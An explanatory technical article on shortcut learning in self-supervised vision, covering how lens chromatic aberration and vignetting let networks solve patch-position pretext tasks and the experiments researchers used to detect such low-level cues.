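# Shortcut learning in self-supervised vision: how colour fringes and other low-level cues solve pretext tasks

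## Learning from unlabelled images, and what counts as a shortcut

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images. A program makes a puzzle from each image, for instance by turning it on its side, and records the solution, which the network learns to produce. Such a puzzle is called a *pretext task*, and its answers have no value in themselves because the program has already recorded them. After training, the network converts an image, or a patch of one, into a vector of numbers called its *representation*. Researchers hope that these numbers describe the picture's content well enough to be useful for other tasks, such as naming an object, finding it or estimating its distance.

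Learning from unlabelled images avoids the cost of annotating them by hand, which Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) argued was too high for internet-sized collections. Their paper, *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, adapted an approach from research on text. Language researchers had trained models to predict the words around a given word. They wanted the vectors that the models learned for each word, which were useful for other tasks, rather than the predictions themselves.

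The user trains a network on a pretext task to get a good representation, but any feature that solves the task lowers the training loss, whether or not it has to do with objects. A watermark or the colour fringes left by a camera lens can be such a feature.

### How researchers judge a representation

A high score on the pretext task is weak evidence of a good representation, so researchers test the representation by reusing it on a labelled task. In *linear evaluation*, they freeze the network, compute its representation of every labelled image, and train only a linear classifier on those vectors. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. It cannot build new features, so its accuracy depends on how well weighted sums of the frozen network's features separate the classes. In *fine-tuning*, training on the labelled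 task also updates the pretrained weights.

The usual score for object detection is *mean average precision* (mAP). A detector proposes boxes, each with a class and a confidence. For each class, the evaluation goes down the list from the most confident box and tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of the real objects found so far). Average precision summarises that curve as one number, and mAP is the mean over classes. Most of the early work used the Pascal VOC 2007 collection, which has 20 classes.

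On that collection, Doersch and colleagues reached 46.3 mAP with the better of two versions of their network, against 39.8 for the same architecture trained from random weights. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, scored 54.2 after pretraining on ImageNet's hand-made labels. The puzzle therefore gave a little under half the improvement that labels gave. But these scores depend on the details of the procedure. When the same researchers rescaled the pretrained weights with a newer method and switched to a faster detector, their score rose to 51.1, and the score for a network with no pretraining but carefully scaled initial weights rose to 45.6. A difference of a point or two between two remedies for a shortcut is therefore meaningful only if both were tested with the same procedure.

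Linear evaluation and fine-tuning can also give very different results, so a poor linear score does not prove that pretraining was useless. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports a case where the task was to detect an abnormality on one side of the body. A linear classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained encoder scored at best 0.605, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning the encoder raised the score to 0.840.

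A good linear evaluation score does not prove that pretraining is responsible for it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear regression on the features of DINOv3, a current self-supervised network, explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals. On the features of an untrained, randomly initialised copy of the network, the regression explained 41% for people and 17% for animals, and a better-tuned regression raised the untrained network's score to 66%. Linear evaluation results therefore need to be reported with an untrained baseline.

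### The relative-position task

The puzzle that Doersch and colleagues designed asks where one piece of a photograph lay in relation to another. They ran it on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, with the labels thrown away. One training example goes as follows:

1. Resize a photograph to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels and cut out a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, without regard to what it shows.
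2. Cut out a second patch of the same size from one of the eight neighbouring places (above left, above, above right, and so on round the first). A gap and small random shifts keep the two from fitting together at the edges.
3. Send each patch through its own branch of the network, a stack of layers modelled on AlexNet. The two branches share their weights, so both compute the same function.
4. Join the two resulting vectors and let the last layers assign a probability to each of the eight places.
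5. Compare the probabilities with the true place and adjust the weights.

After training, one branch is enough to turn a single patch into a representation, and the layers that compared two patches are no longer needed.

The branches join late by design. Only two layers receive input from both patches, which leaves little capacity for comparing them directly, so each branch has to interpret its patch mostly on its own. The researchers also deliberately took both patches from the same photograph, so that they share colour statistics and lighting. They had considered training the network to tell real images from images with one patch replaced by a patch from another image, but rejected this because the network could have detected the swap from differences in colour statistics and lighting.

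The researchers argue that this task should teach a model about objects because an object's parts have a fairly fixed arrangement. A viewer who recognises a cat's eye and ear knows that the ear goes above, but someone who sees only two furry textures has to guess. Doing well on the task should therefore require recognising objects and their parts.

Their measurements support this only in part. On VOC 2007 images, the trained network placed 38.4% of patch pairs correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and people did about as well as the network. Accuracy was nearly the same, 39.2%, on patches from within large, clearly visible objects, though it should have been higher if the network solved the task by recognising objects. On cars alone it rose to 45.6%. The researchers concluded that the network was almost as sensitive to the layout of the rest of the scene as to objects. Its representation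 still improved object detection, and that result made the method influential.

### Two further puzzles, and what has replaced them

Another pretext task that recurs in the literature on shortcuts is the *jigsaw task*, which Noroozi and Favaro introduced in 2016. A program cuts an image into a three-by-three grid of patches and shuffles them. The network processes the patches, and a small classifier on top predicts which permutation the program applied.

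For the *rotation task*, Gidaris and colleagues (2018) rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle of each copy. They expected that the network would have to know what objects look like to tell which way up they belong.

Encoders for general use now come from other kinds of training. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three dominant approaches, which are self-supervision on images alone, contrastive training that matches images with texts, and training to write captions. Its own model combines the first two. The main reference for self-supervision is *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), whose model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on some 1.7 billion curated web images and smaller additional sets. The model learns to produce representations that agree across different crops of an image and to predict the representations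 of hidden patches. The image-text encoder SigLIP 2 learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs, and *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists it as the visual front end of the multimodal models Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2. Some production models, including Gemma 4 12B, have dropped the separate encoder (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*). By comparison, a typical network in a shortcut study of 2020 had about 24 million parameters and 1.3 million training images, so the scores from those years are out of date, but shortcuts are still a problem. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 2 billion images to fill in hidden pixels, and enlarged the hidden areas because a network could otherwise copy from neighbouring visible patches.

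### Two views of what a shortcut is

Doersch and colleagues wrote about "trivial" solutions. In their account, the designer wants the network to extract high-level semantics (what the picture shows), and a shortcut is a low-level cue that lets the network find the answer without doing so. One such cue is a line that continues from one patch into the next.

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as an easily learned feature that predicts the answer to the pretext task and lets the network stop learning once it finds that feature. They do not consider whether the feature is useful for other tasks, because the person who pretrains a network usually does not know what others will use it for.

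In the rotation task, a watermark's lettering shows which way up the picture belongs, but it doesn't help to recognise animals. A dog's eyes are also an easy cue, because they sit above the muzzle in an upright picture, but an animal classifier needs them. Both cues are shortcuts if the term covers any easy cue, but if it covers only cues that don't help with the intended task, the watermark is a shortcut and the eyes are part of the intended solution. The watermark could still be useful for a different task, such as detecting watermarks.

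If shortcuts are useless by definition, the designer should remove them from the images. But if a shortcut may be useful, removing it loses information, and it is better to train the network to learn both the easy cue and the harder ones. Minderer and colleagues therefore trained on both original images and images that a second network had altered to weaken the easy cues, and combined the representations from the two.

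The 2015 results give some support for their caution. The network that Doersch and colleagues trained on patch positions estimated the orientation of surfaces in indoor scenes as well as one trained on ImageNet labels, with a mean error of 33.2 degrees against 33.3, although it was far worse at detecting objects. Features that do little to identify an object can therefore still help a good deal in estimating its geometry. This makes the second definition safer for a designer, although it counts some good features as shortcuts.

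An easy cue is harmful because learning stops once the network can solve the task with it. Minderer and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. When they trained a rotation network on the clean images, a linear classifier using its representation identified the correct class 81.8% of the time. They then added a small arrow to a corner of every training image, so that the network could predict the rotation without using the objects, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 17.8%, not far above guessing.

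A shortcut works on new images of the same kind as the training images and fails only when the data differ in some systematic way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use this to distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fail even on new images of the same kind. In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes changed places. In a pretext task, a camera's colour fringes appear in both the training and validation photographs, so a small gap between training and validation accuracy does not show that the network has avoided using them.

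### Why training finds the easy feature first

The loss function partly explains why a network that finds a shortcut tends to learn little else. Pretext tasks with a fixed set of answers mostly use cross-entropy, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The slope of this loss with respect to the network's score for that answer is *p* − 1. At the start of the relative-position task, *p* is about 1/8 and the slope is −0.875. If a cue such as a continuing line lifts *p* to 0.99, the slope becomes −0.01, which is nearly ninety times weaker, and that pair of patches provides almost no further training signal. Geirhos and colleagues make the more general point that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. A cue present in only some of the images therefore does partial damage, because the others still produce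 a large loss.

This explains why a network stops at the first sufficient feature, but not why that feature tends to be low-level. To explain the latter, Geirhos and colleagues point to the whole learning set-up. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps on random batches of examples, tends to find simple functions, and large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share. The training data determine which cues exist, and more data of the same kind rarely remove them. Architecture matters too. The star-and-moon network relied on location because each of its units was connected to every pixel, whereas a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have used location so easily.

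Their summary, that deep networks always learn the easiest solution, risks being circular if "easiest" just means whatever the network learned. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoided this problem by controlling ease and usefulness separately. They generated data with two hidden features that each predicted a binary label. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The other was right less often, but they could make it more *available*, for example by increasing its amplitude in the input. They then measured how much more a network relied on the available feature than the statistically best classifier would.

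When the second feature was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the first, networks relied on it much more than its accuracy justified. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity produced it, and greater depth increased it. The bias also appeared in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably.

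These were supervised tasks with two artificial cues, so they do not measure the bias in any pretext task. But the patch and rotation puzzles are also classification problems, and there is no obvious reason for the preference to vanish when a program supplies the labels. Hermann and colleagues treat a feature as more available when it is strong or repeated across the input, and when it takes little computation to extract from the raw pixels. A colour fringe is faint, but it recurs along many edges of a patch and a filter a few pixels wide can detect it, whereas recognising a cat's ear takes many layers.

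## How colour fringing reveals where a patch came from

A colour fringe helps a network solve the relative-position task because the fringe's direction and size depend on its position in the photograph. Fringes come from *chromatic aberration*, the failure of a camera lens to focus all colours at the same point. Glass bends blue light more than red, so a ray of white light leaves the lens as a narrow fan of colours.

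### Lateral and longitudinal aberration

In *longitudinal chromatic aberration*, the colours come into focus at different distances behind the camera lens. If green is sharp on the sensor, red and blue are slightly blurred. The blur spreads to both sides of an edge, so the fringe does not point towards any part of the image.

*Lateral chromatic aberration*, the lens fault that reveals a patch's position, occurs when a camera lens magnifies the colours by slightly different amounts. The red, green and blue images of the scene may all be sharp, but they differ in size and so do not line up.

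Both kinds of aberration can affect the same edge. In *Removing chromatic aberration by digital image processing*, Chung, Kim and Song (2010) examined a photograph in which lateral aberration had moved the red channel by about 2 pixels and longitudinal aberration had blurred the blue channel into a fringe about 8 pixels wide. The wider fringe was easier to see but gave less information about position in the image.

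Johnson and Farid (2006), in *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Chromatic Aberration*, derived the pattern of lateral aberration from Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light meets glass to the angle at which it continues. Their derivation treats the camera lens as a single refracting element:

1. Red and blue light from one point in the scene arrive at the same angle, so *n*(red) sin θ(red) = *n*(blue) sin θ(blue). Here *n* is the refractive index of the glass for that colour and θ is the angle after refraction.
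2. A ray that leaves at angle θ reaches the sensor at a distance *x* = *f* tan θ from the centre, where *f* is the distance from the camera lens to the sensor.
3. The two angles are almost equal, so their cosines are too, and dividing both sides by the cosine turns the sines into tangents.
4. The result is *x*(red) ≈ [*n*(blue)/*n*(red)] × *x*(blue).

The ratio in the last step is the same everywhere in the picture, so the red image is an enlarged copy of the blue one. The colours coincide at the centre. Elsewhere they separate along a line from the centre, and the separation doubles when the distance from the centre doubles.

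Manufacturers reduce the fault with an *achromatic doublet*, a pair of elements made of different glasses that brings two wavelengths together but cannot do so for every wavelength. If it aligns red and blue, green stays slightly out of place, and magenta (red plus blue) and green fringes appear at high-contrast edges. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) say in *Dissecting Image Crops* that the green image is then slightly smaller than the other two. They inferred that this inward shift of green was the most common misalignment in their collection of about 700,000 Flickr photographs. Doersch and colleagues had also named green as the colour that usually shrinks.

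### From an offset to a position

Suppose a camera lens aligns the red and blue images but scales the green image by 1 − *e* about the optical centre, where *e* is a small number. A detail at position **r** from that centre in red and blue appears at (1 − *e*)**r** in green, so the green offset is −*e***r**. When *e* is positive, the offset points towards the centre, and its length is *e* times the distance from the centre.

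For example, an image might be 600 by 450 pixels, with the optical centre in the middle and *e* = 0.002. With *x* measured to the right of the centre and *y* downwards, a patch centred at (−200, −150), in the upper left, has a green offset of (0.4, 0.3) pixels. Its right-hand neighbour is 144 pixels away (96 for the patch and 48 for the gap), at (−56, −150), and has an offset of (0.112, 0.3). Subtracting the neighbour's offset from the first patch's gives (0.288, 0), and dividing by *e* gives (144, 0), which is the step from the first patch to the second.

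In general, if the patches lie at **r**₁ and **r**₂ and have offsets **o**₁ and **o**₂, then **o**₁ − **o**₂ = *e*(**r**₂ − **r**₁). The eight answers in the relative-position task lie 45 degrees apart, so a network needs only the direction of **o**₁ − **o**₂, not the distance between the patches. That direction is the same for any positive *e*, so the network can use the cue on photographs from unknown cameras without estimating *e*. Doersch and colleagues randomly shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels, but this turns the direction by about 6 degrees at most, which is too little to change the answer.

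The rule depends on the sign of *e*. If a lens enlarges green instead of shrinking it, the offsets reverse direction and the same rule gives "left" where the answer is "right". A network cannot detect this mistake from the offsets alone, because reversing the sign of *e* changes them in the same way as moving both patches to the opposite side of the centre. The cue is reliable only if most photographs in the dataset share one sign. A network can learn that sign during training, but it will then give wrong answers for photographs with the opposite sign.

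Even one patch's fringes narrow down where the other patch can be. Doersch and colleagues cut their patches from a regular grid, where a corner patch has three neighbours instead of eight. If the fringes place a patch in the upper-left corner, the other patch can only be to its right, directly below it, or diagonally below and to the right.

### How a filter detects an offset smaller than a pixel

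An offset of 0.4 pixels noticeably changes the colour at a sharp edge. At a grey edge whose brightness *I*(*x*) rises from left to right, red and blue both follow *I*(*x*), while green, shifted to the right by δ pixels, follows *I*(*x* − δ). For a small shift this is approximately *I*(*x*) − δ*I*′(*x*), where *I*′ is the slope of the brightness. A filter that subtracts the average of red and blue from green therefore gives approximately −δ*I*′(*x*), whose size is the offset multiplied by the steepness of the edge.

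If the brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, rises by 200 levels over 4 pixels, the slope is 50 levels per pixel. An offset of 0.4 pixels then makes green 20 levels darker than red and blue, and the edge looks slightly magenta. In the example's neighbouring patch, the horizontal offset is 0.112 pixels, so the difference is about 6 levels. The first layer of a convolutional network can compute this difference because each of its filters has separate weights for the three colours. When Van Hoorick and Vondrick trained a network to predict where patches came from, its first-layer filters responded strongly to alternations of green and magenta.

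The formula also explains why smooth patches carry no cue. In a clear sky the slope is close to zero, so the filter's response is close to zero whatever the offset. Johnson and Farid had the same problem when they estimated aberration from small blocks of a photograph, so they used only the 50 blocks per image with the steepest average gradients.

A single edge shows only the part of the offset that runs across it. A vertical edge shows the horizontal part, and an edge that points at the optical centre shows none of it. Imatest, which makes image-quality testing software, therefore recommends measuring lateral aberration near the sides or corners, on edges that run around the centre rather than towards it. A network needs edges in at least two directions within the patch to recover the full offset.

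The network must also distinguish dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones, because the same offset produces magenta in one case and green in the other. A filter for brightness gradients can make this distinction, and later layers can combine the two responses.

A green leaf against a pink flower also produces a change between green and magenta, so an object's own colours could be mistaken for a fringe. Chung and colleagues describe a way to tell them apart. Across an edge without aberration, the difference between red and green and the difference between blue and green each stay between their values on the two sides. In a fringe, at least one of these differences falls outside that range. It is unknown whether networks use this property, but it shows that a few neighbouring pixels are enough to distinguish a fringe from an object's own colour.

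### How large the fringes are

Resizing a photograph changes the width of its fringes in pixels but not *e*, so *e* is better for comparing cameras. Johnson and Farid measured it on a 6.3-megapixel Nikon with two zoom lenses, at nine focal lengths and many apertures. The magnification of red or blue relative to green ranged from 0.9987 to 1.0009. The largest departure from 1 was 0.0013, or about 2.4 pixels in the corner of a 3020 by 2008 pixel image. Some values were below 1, so green was not always the smallest image, even on one camera.

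In *Calibration and Removal of Lateral Chromatic Aberration in Images* (2006), Mallon and Whelan photographed chessboard patterns with three camera set-ups of 4 to 6 megapixels. Red and blue were misaligned with green by 0.41 to 1.18 pixels on average. If the measured points covered the picture evenly, these averages correspond to an *e* of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0012. The 2-pixel shift in the photograph from Chung and colleagues implies a value of at least 0.0016, if they had not cropped it.

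The worked example's value of 0.002 therefore describes a badly fringed photograph. With an *e* of 0.0005, the offsets of neighbouring patches differ by only 0.07 pixels, which changes the brightness by about 4 levels at the steep edge described above. Image noise could hide a difference of that size at a single edge, but if a patch has many edges, a network can average over them.

Forensic software can recover the pattern of colour fringing from part of a photograph. Johnson and Farid estimated the aberration in blocks of 300 by 300 pixels, and the direction of the colour offsets differed from a whole-image estimate by 14.8 degrees on average. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, and whole-image estimates differed from careful calibration by 20.3 degrees on average. JPEG compression at quality 75 raised that error to 28.9 degrees, so ordinary compression weakens the cue but doesn't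 remove it.

Most of these measurements are about twenty years old and cover conventional cameras rather than phones. In *ViT-SpSH*, Bernacki and Scherer (2026) described chromatic aberration as still common in digital photography. They trained a detector on about 800 photographs, at least 400 of which had evident fringes, but they needed examples with and without fringes, so these numbers do not show how often fringes occur.

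### What weakens the cue

Better optics reduce *e*. Some camera lenses bring three or four wavelengths together instead of two, but Yerushalmy and Hel-Or (2010), in *Digital Image Forgery Detection Based on Lens and Sensor Aberration*, point out that even expensive lenses leave some aberration. Imatest lists ultrawide, long telephoto and extreme zoom lenses as the types that still have a problem with fringing.

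Software correction has probably done more to weaken the cue. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two by interpolation, a step called *demosaicing*. Imatest states that software can remove lateral aberration fully before this step but only partly after it. A camera that corrects its own raw data can therefore produce photographs with almost no usable offset, while correcting a finished image leaves some behind. *Chromatic Aberration Correction*, a guide for the open-source vision library OpenCV, describes how to calibrate a camera and then realign the colour channels of its pictures. This works because the lens produces the same aberration in every image. For the same reason, a dataset from a single camera with a fixed lens gives a network one consistent sign of *e* to learn.

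Realigning the channels does not always remove the fringes. Kang (2007), in *Automatic Removal of Chromatic Aberration from a Single Image*, found that varying defocus and the camera's own sharpening also alter the colours at edges. Yerushalmy and Hel-Or describe *purple fringing*, a blue-purple halo on the side of a bright object that faces away from the image centre. Rescaling a channel cannot cancel this halo because the opposite side of the object stays almost unchanged. The halo's direction also shows where the centre lies. They attribute the halo partly to the CCD sensors of the time. Most cameras now use CMOS sensors, so its strength may differ today.

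Cropping and an off-centre camera lens matter little for this task. Mallon and Whelan found that the centre of the aberration generally does not coincide with the centre of the image, and cropping a photograph on one side moves the two centres further apart. A network that assumes they coincide will misjudge the position of each patch, but by the same amount, so the error cancels when it compares them. The equation for **o**₁ − **o**₂ therefore contains the step between the patches but not the position of the centre. Cropping does harm a network that tries to infer from one patch which neighbours are possible.

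Halving a photograph's width and height halves every colour offset in pixels. But Doersch and colleagues placed their patches 144 pixels apart after resizing the photographs, so the offsets of neighbouring patches still differ by 144*e* pixels, whatever the size of the original. Shrinking the patches themselves after cutting them out does weaken the cue. Doersch and colleagues reduced some patches to as few as 100 pixels in total before enlarging them again. At 10 by 10 pixels, an offset of 0.4 pixels becomes about 0.04, and enlarging the patch doesn't restore the lost detail.

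The proportional model is also only an approximation. Mallon and Whelan add a term that grows with the cube of the distance from the centre, and others for misaligned lens elements. If the cubic term opposes the proportional one, the offset grows up to a certain distance and then shrinks. Beyond that distance, when two patches lie on the same line out from the centre, the farther one has the smaller offset, so a network that relies on the proportional model will reverse their order.

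## Testing whether a network reads position from low-level cues

A photograph can contain colour fringes that a network ignores, and a network can encode the fringes without relying on them for its answers. Finding the fringes in the images therefore does not show that the network relies on them. Looking at which patches the network represents as similar takes the least work, so it makes sense to do that before training further networks or altering the images.

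### Nearest neighbours

Doersch and colleagues cut out patches at random and computed their trained network's representation of each. For a given patch, they listed the patches with the most similar representations. If the network had learned about objects, a car wheel should match other car wheels. In their early experiments, some patches instead matched patches from the same position in their own images, regardless of content, because their colour fringes were alike.

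This test can reveal a cue that nobody was looking for. The researchers had already guarded against continuing lines and were surprised to find another easy solution.

The test is less useful for measuring how common the problem is. Place and content are correlated, since sky tends to be at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom, so only matches between patches with different content count as evidence. A few striking examples do not show how often such matches occur. To estimate how often the network matches patches by position, a designer can divide each photograph into 16 cells and record how often a patch and its nearest neighbour come from the same cell. Repeating the count with an untrained network and one trained on object labels gives a baseline. Doersch and colleagues ran both networks when they judged matches by content, and even the untrained one did reasonably well in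 a few cases.

A network may use colour fringes to read position even if its lists of nearest neighbours show no sign of this. The similarity between two vectors depends on all of their entries, so fringes that affect only a few entries will hardly change the list of neighbours. The layers that solve the pretext task can still give those few entries a large weight.

### Predicting absolute position

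To test how well fringes reveal a patch's position, Doersch and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates of single ImageNet patches. They described its overall accuracy as not very high, but it did surprisingly well on some photographs. On the best 10% of images, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre of the image. Colour projection, which removes each pixel's component along the green-magenta axis, raised the error on the best 10% to 0.321.

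The unit is not stated, but it is probably close to the side length of the image. Points placed at random in a square with sides of length 1 have a root-mean-square distance of 0.408 from the centre, and the figure for patches would be lower because their centres cannot reach the edge.

Choosing the best 10% of images makes the network look more accurate than it is, because errors vary with luck as well as with what the network has learned. Suppose a network has learned nothing and always guesses the centre of that square. If the test uses 16 random patches per image, some images will by chance supply patches close to the centre. On the 10% of images with the lowest error, the average error is about 0.35, 15% below the true chance level. Doersch and colleagues do not state how many patches they used per image or whether they computed the chance error on the same selected images, so the size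 of this bias in their figures is unknown.

The error after colour projection was 13% below chance, which is no better than the network in this example achieves by luck. This result may therefore show no remaining ability to locate patches. The rise in error from 0.255 to 0.321 is stronger evidence, because the selection lowered both figures. Projection removed more than half of the improvement over the chance error of 0.371. The loss of colour fringes is the most likely reason, but projection also makes grass less green, and grass is a clue that a patch comes from the lower part of a photograph.

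Selecting the images without looking at the errors avoids the bias. A designer could select images with many steep edges, where fringes should be visible, or choose images using half of each image's patches and measure the error on the other half.

Even a well-designed test of this kind measures only what a network *can* learn from the images, which may differ from what the pretext network has learned. It can also miss a usable cue, because cropping a photograph causes errors in predicting absolute position but does not affect the comparison of two patches' fringes.

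### Changing the cue and watching the answers

Van Hoorick and Vondrick altered the cue itself. They collected Flickr photographs by searching for the 10,000 most common English words, rotated portrait photographs to landscape, and kept those with a width-to-height ratio of 1.5. They used versions up to 2,048 pixels wide because shrinking an image damages the fine detail in which lens faults appear. They used 90% of the roughly 700,000 photographs for training and the rest for validation and testing.

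The network received a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, about 5% as wide as the photograph, and had to choose which cell of a four-by-four grid it came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. It was most confident, and usually more accurate, on patches with a lot of texture and many edges, which often had visible colour fringes. It was least confident on smooth or blurred patches. When the researchers kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose considerably. Selecting by confidence, unlike selecting by error, does not use the right answers, so the improvement shows that some patches really are easier to place.

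That pattern fits the fringe explanation but doesn't prove it, because patches with many edges also contain more recognisable content. The researchers therefore took 3,500 test photographs and shrank the green channel slightly around the centre, as an imperfect camera lens would. The network's accuracy at placing patches rose considerably. It rose most when the shrinkage was small, and the researchers suggest that shrinking the channel further made the photographs unrealistic.

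The most convincing part of this result is that accuracy rose when the researchers shrank the green channel, and also when they enlarged red or blue, which produces similar fringes. If the alteration had only made the photographs unfamiliar, accuracy would have fallen whether they shrank or enlarged a channel. By comparison, any change in colour saturation slightly reduced accuracy. Saturation changes affect colours the same way everywhere, so they add no information about position.

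The researchers tested a second lens fault, *vignetting*, in which a photograph gets darker towards its edges. The direction in which a patch brightens then points to the centre. They divided each pixel's brightness by

*g*(*r*) = 1 + 2.0625*r*² + 8.75*r*⁴ + 0.0313*r*⁶,

where *r* is the distance from the centre and equals 1 at the corners, and they varied the strength of the effect between none and full. Patch localisation improved again. At full strength, though, the formula leaves the corners with only about 8% of their brightness, far darker than in most photographs. The experiment shows that the network can use vignetting, but not that it gains much from the weak vignetting that modern cameras leave.

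The same limitation applies to the green channel. Exaggerating a cue shows that the network responds to it, but measuring how much the network relies on the cue at its natural strength requires weakening or removing it. The researchers did this crudely by testing the network on greyscale photographs. Accuracy fell from 21% to 15%, a loss of about 40% of the network's advantage over guessing. That figure includes the loss of ordinary colour cues such as blue sky, and some of the fall may have occurred because the network had trained on colour photographs.

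Colour offsets allow a more precise test for the relative-position task. If two side-by-side patches have green offsets of (0.4, 0.3) and (0.112, 0.3) pixels, shifting the green channels so that the patches exchange offsets reverses the difference between them. A network that relies on fringes should then change its answer from "right" to "left", while one that relies on the objects should give the same answer as before. Shifting a channel by a fraction of a pixel also blurs it slightly, so the test needs a control in which both green channels move by the same amount, which blurs them but leaves the difference between the offsets unchanged. Planting an artificial cue in the images instead would test whether a network would use a cue of that kind, not whether it uses the ones already there.

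### Separating lens traces from composition

A network can also locate a patch by recognising what it shows. To separate the two sources of information, Van Hoorick and Vondrick gave networks the related task of deciding whether a photograph had been cropped. They cropped half of the photographs, keeping between 50% and 90% of each side. One network received only 16 small patches, in which lens traces are visible. A second received only a thumbnail of 224 by 149 pixels, which shows the composition but loses the fine detail. A third received both.

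The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test photographs | Patches only | Thumbnail only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 77 | 79 | 86 |
| Flickr, without people | 73 | 75 | 81 |
| Upright views | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| Strong vanishing lines | 79 | 75 | 82 |
| Tilted views | 70 | 58 | 71 |
| Textures | 67 | 54 | 66 |
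| Smooth surfaces | 55 | 51 | 50 |

On tilted views and textures, where composition gives little help, the thumbnail network did only slightly better than guessing, but the patch network kept much of its accuracy. On smooth surfaces such as white walls, which have almost no edges for a fringe to appear on, the patch network also fell close to chance. One would expect both results if the patch network relied largely on lens traces. But the researchers took the photographs for the last five rows themselves, with two phones. Each set contains only 15 to 127 pictures, so differences of a few points in those rows are not meaningful.

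Removing colour from the Flickr photographs reduced the patch network's accuracy from 77% to 72% and the thumbnail network's from 79% to 78%. The patches evidently contain a good deal of information about cropping that does not depend on colour. The researchers attribute this information to vignetting and to photographers' habits, such as placing people in the middle.

Sixteen people who judged 100 of the Flickr photographs were right 67% of the time. This suggests that the networks used information that people miss, but the comparison is uneven because the networks had trained for this task on about 630,000 photographs.

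The researchers found several shortcuts in their own test. A cropped photograph is smaller than the original, so reducing both to the same thumbnail size leaves different traces in the pixels, and a network can learn to recognise those traces instead of the crop. They therefore resized every photograph three times to random dimensions, with randomly chosen methods, before making the thumbnail. To check that this worked, they replaced cropping with a plain reduction to the same size. The thumbnail network's accuracy fell to 50%, so it was no longer detecting the resizing.

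The network that received both inputs could also compare the scale of the patches with the scale of the thumbnail and infer that the photograph had been larger. The researchers removed this clue by adding a random resizing step before they cut the patches.

They found another problem in how they grouped the training examples. When every patch in a batch came from the same cell, training accuracy was unnaturally high, but validation accuracy was not. They suspected batch normalisation, which rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch and so lets information pass between examples. Mixing the cells within each batch solved the problem. Unlike the colour-fringe shortcut, this one showed up as a gap between training and validation accuracy, because the cue came from the training procedure and was absent at validation.

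### What accuracy on the pretext task can show

A designer can also check the network's accuracy on the pretext task without a further experiment. For Doersch and colleagues it was 38.4%, against 12.5% for guessing. Two very different networks could achieve that score. One could use a low-level cue that solves 30% of the pairs and guess on the rest, which gives about 39%. The other could recognise something in every pair and narrow the eight possible positions down to two or three.

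The nearly identical score inside large objects, 39.2%, is evidence against the network having relied on recognising objects, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut. Fringes appear on edges in both objects and backgrounds, and backgrounds also have a meaningful layout, with sky above buildings and buildings above streets. A network could therefore have scored about the same inside the objects as outside whether it used fringes or understood the layout of scenes. The higher accuracy on cars, 45.6%, could come from the fixed arrangement of their parts or from their many sharp, high-contrast edges.

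People's accuracy on the task was similar to the network's, but they may have solved it differently. Comparing which pairs each got wrong would be more informative. If the network succeeded on pairs that people found impossible, such as two patches of the same gravel, it was probably using something other than the patches' content.

Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, tested whether a better pretext score means a better representation. They trained six convolutional architectures, at several widths, on four tasks: rotation, jigsaw, relative position, and recognising altered copies of the same image. They evaluated each representation with a linear classifier on ImageNet.

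Pretext accuracy was a reasonable guide to representation quality within one architecture, but not between architectures. The widest version of VGG19, an older design, was the best at the rotation task, but a linear classifier on its representation reached only 22.7% on ImageNet. The widest RevNet50, a newer design, was less accurate at predicting rotations but reached 53.7%. With labelled training, VGG19 scored 75.0%, close to the newer designs, so it is not a poor network in general.

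Small changes in design could also matter. Three variants of ResNet50 performed about equally well on the pretext tasks, but after training on relative position, their narrowest versions scored 46.8%, 42.2% and 38.6% in linear evaluation.

Kolesnikov and colleagues offer an explanation for VGG19's results that doesn't involve a shortcut. The quality of its representations declined towards the last layers, which they think specialise in the pretext task and discard general information that earlier layers extracted. ResNet and RevNet have connections that carry information past each layer, and their last layers gave the best representations. A high pretext score with poor transfer can therefore mean that the designer took the representation from the wrong layer. Testing several layers helps to rule this out, although even the earlier layers of VGG19 did worse than ResNet and RevNet.

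Their relative-position networks placed roughly 55% to 70% of pairs correctly, far more than the 2015 network. Comparing colour fringes can explain little of this increase. The researchers converted each patch to greyscale with probability two thirds, independently of the other patch, so only one pair in nine had colour in both. Accuracy alone can't show whether the higher score comes from better recognition or from cues that survive in greyscale.

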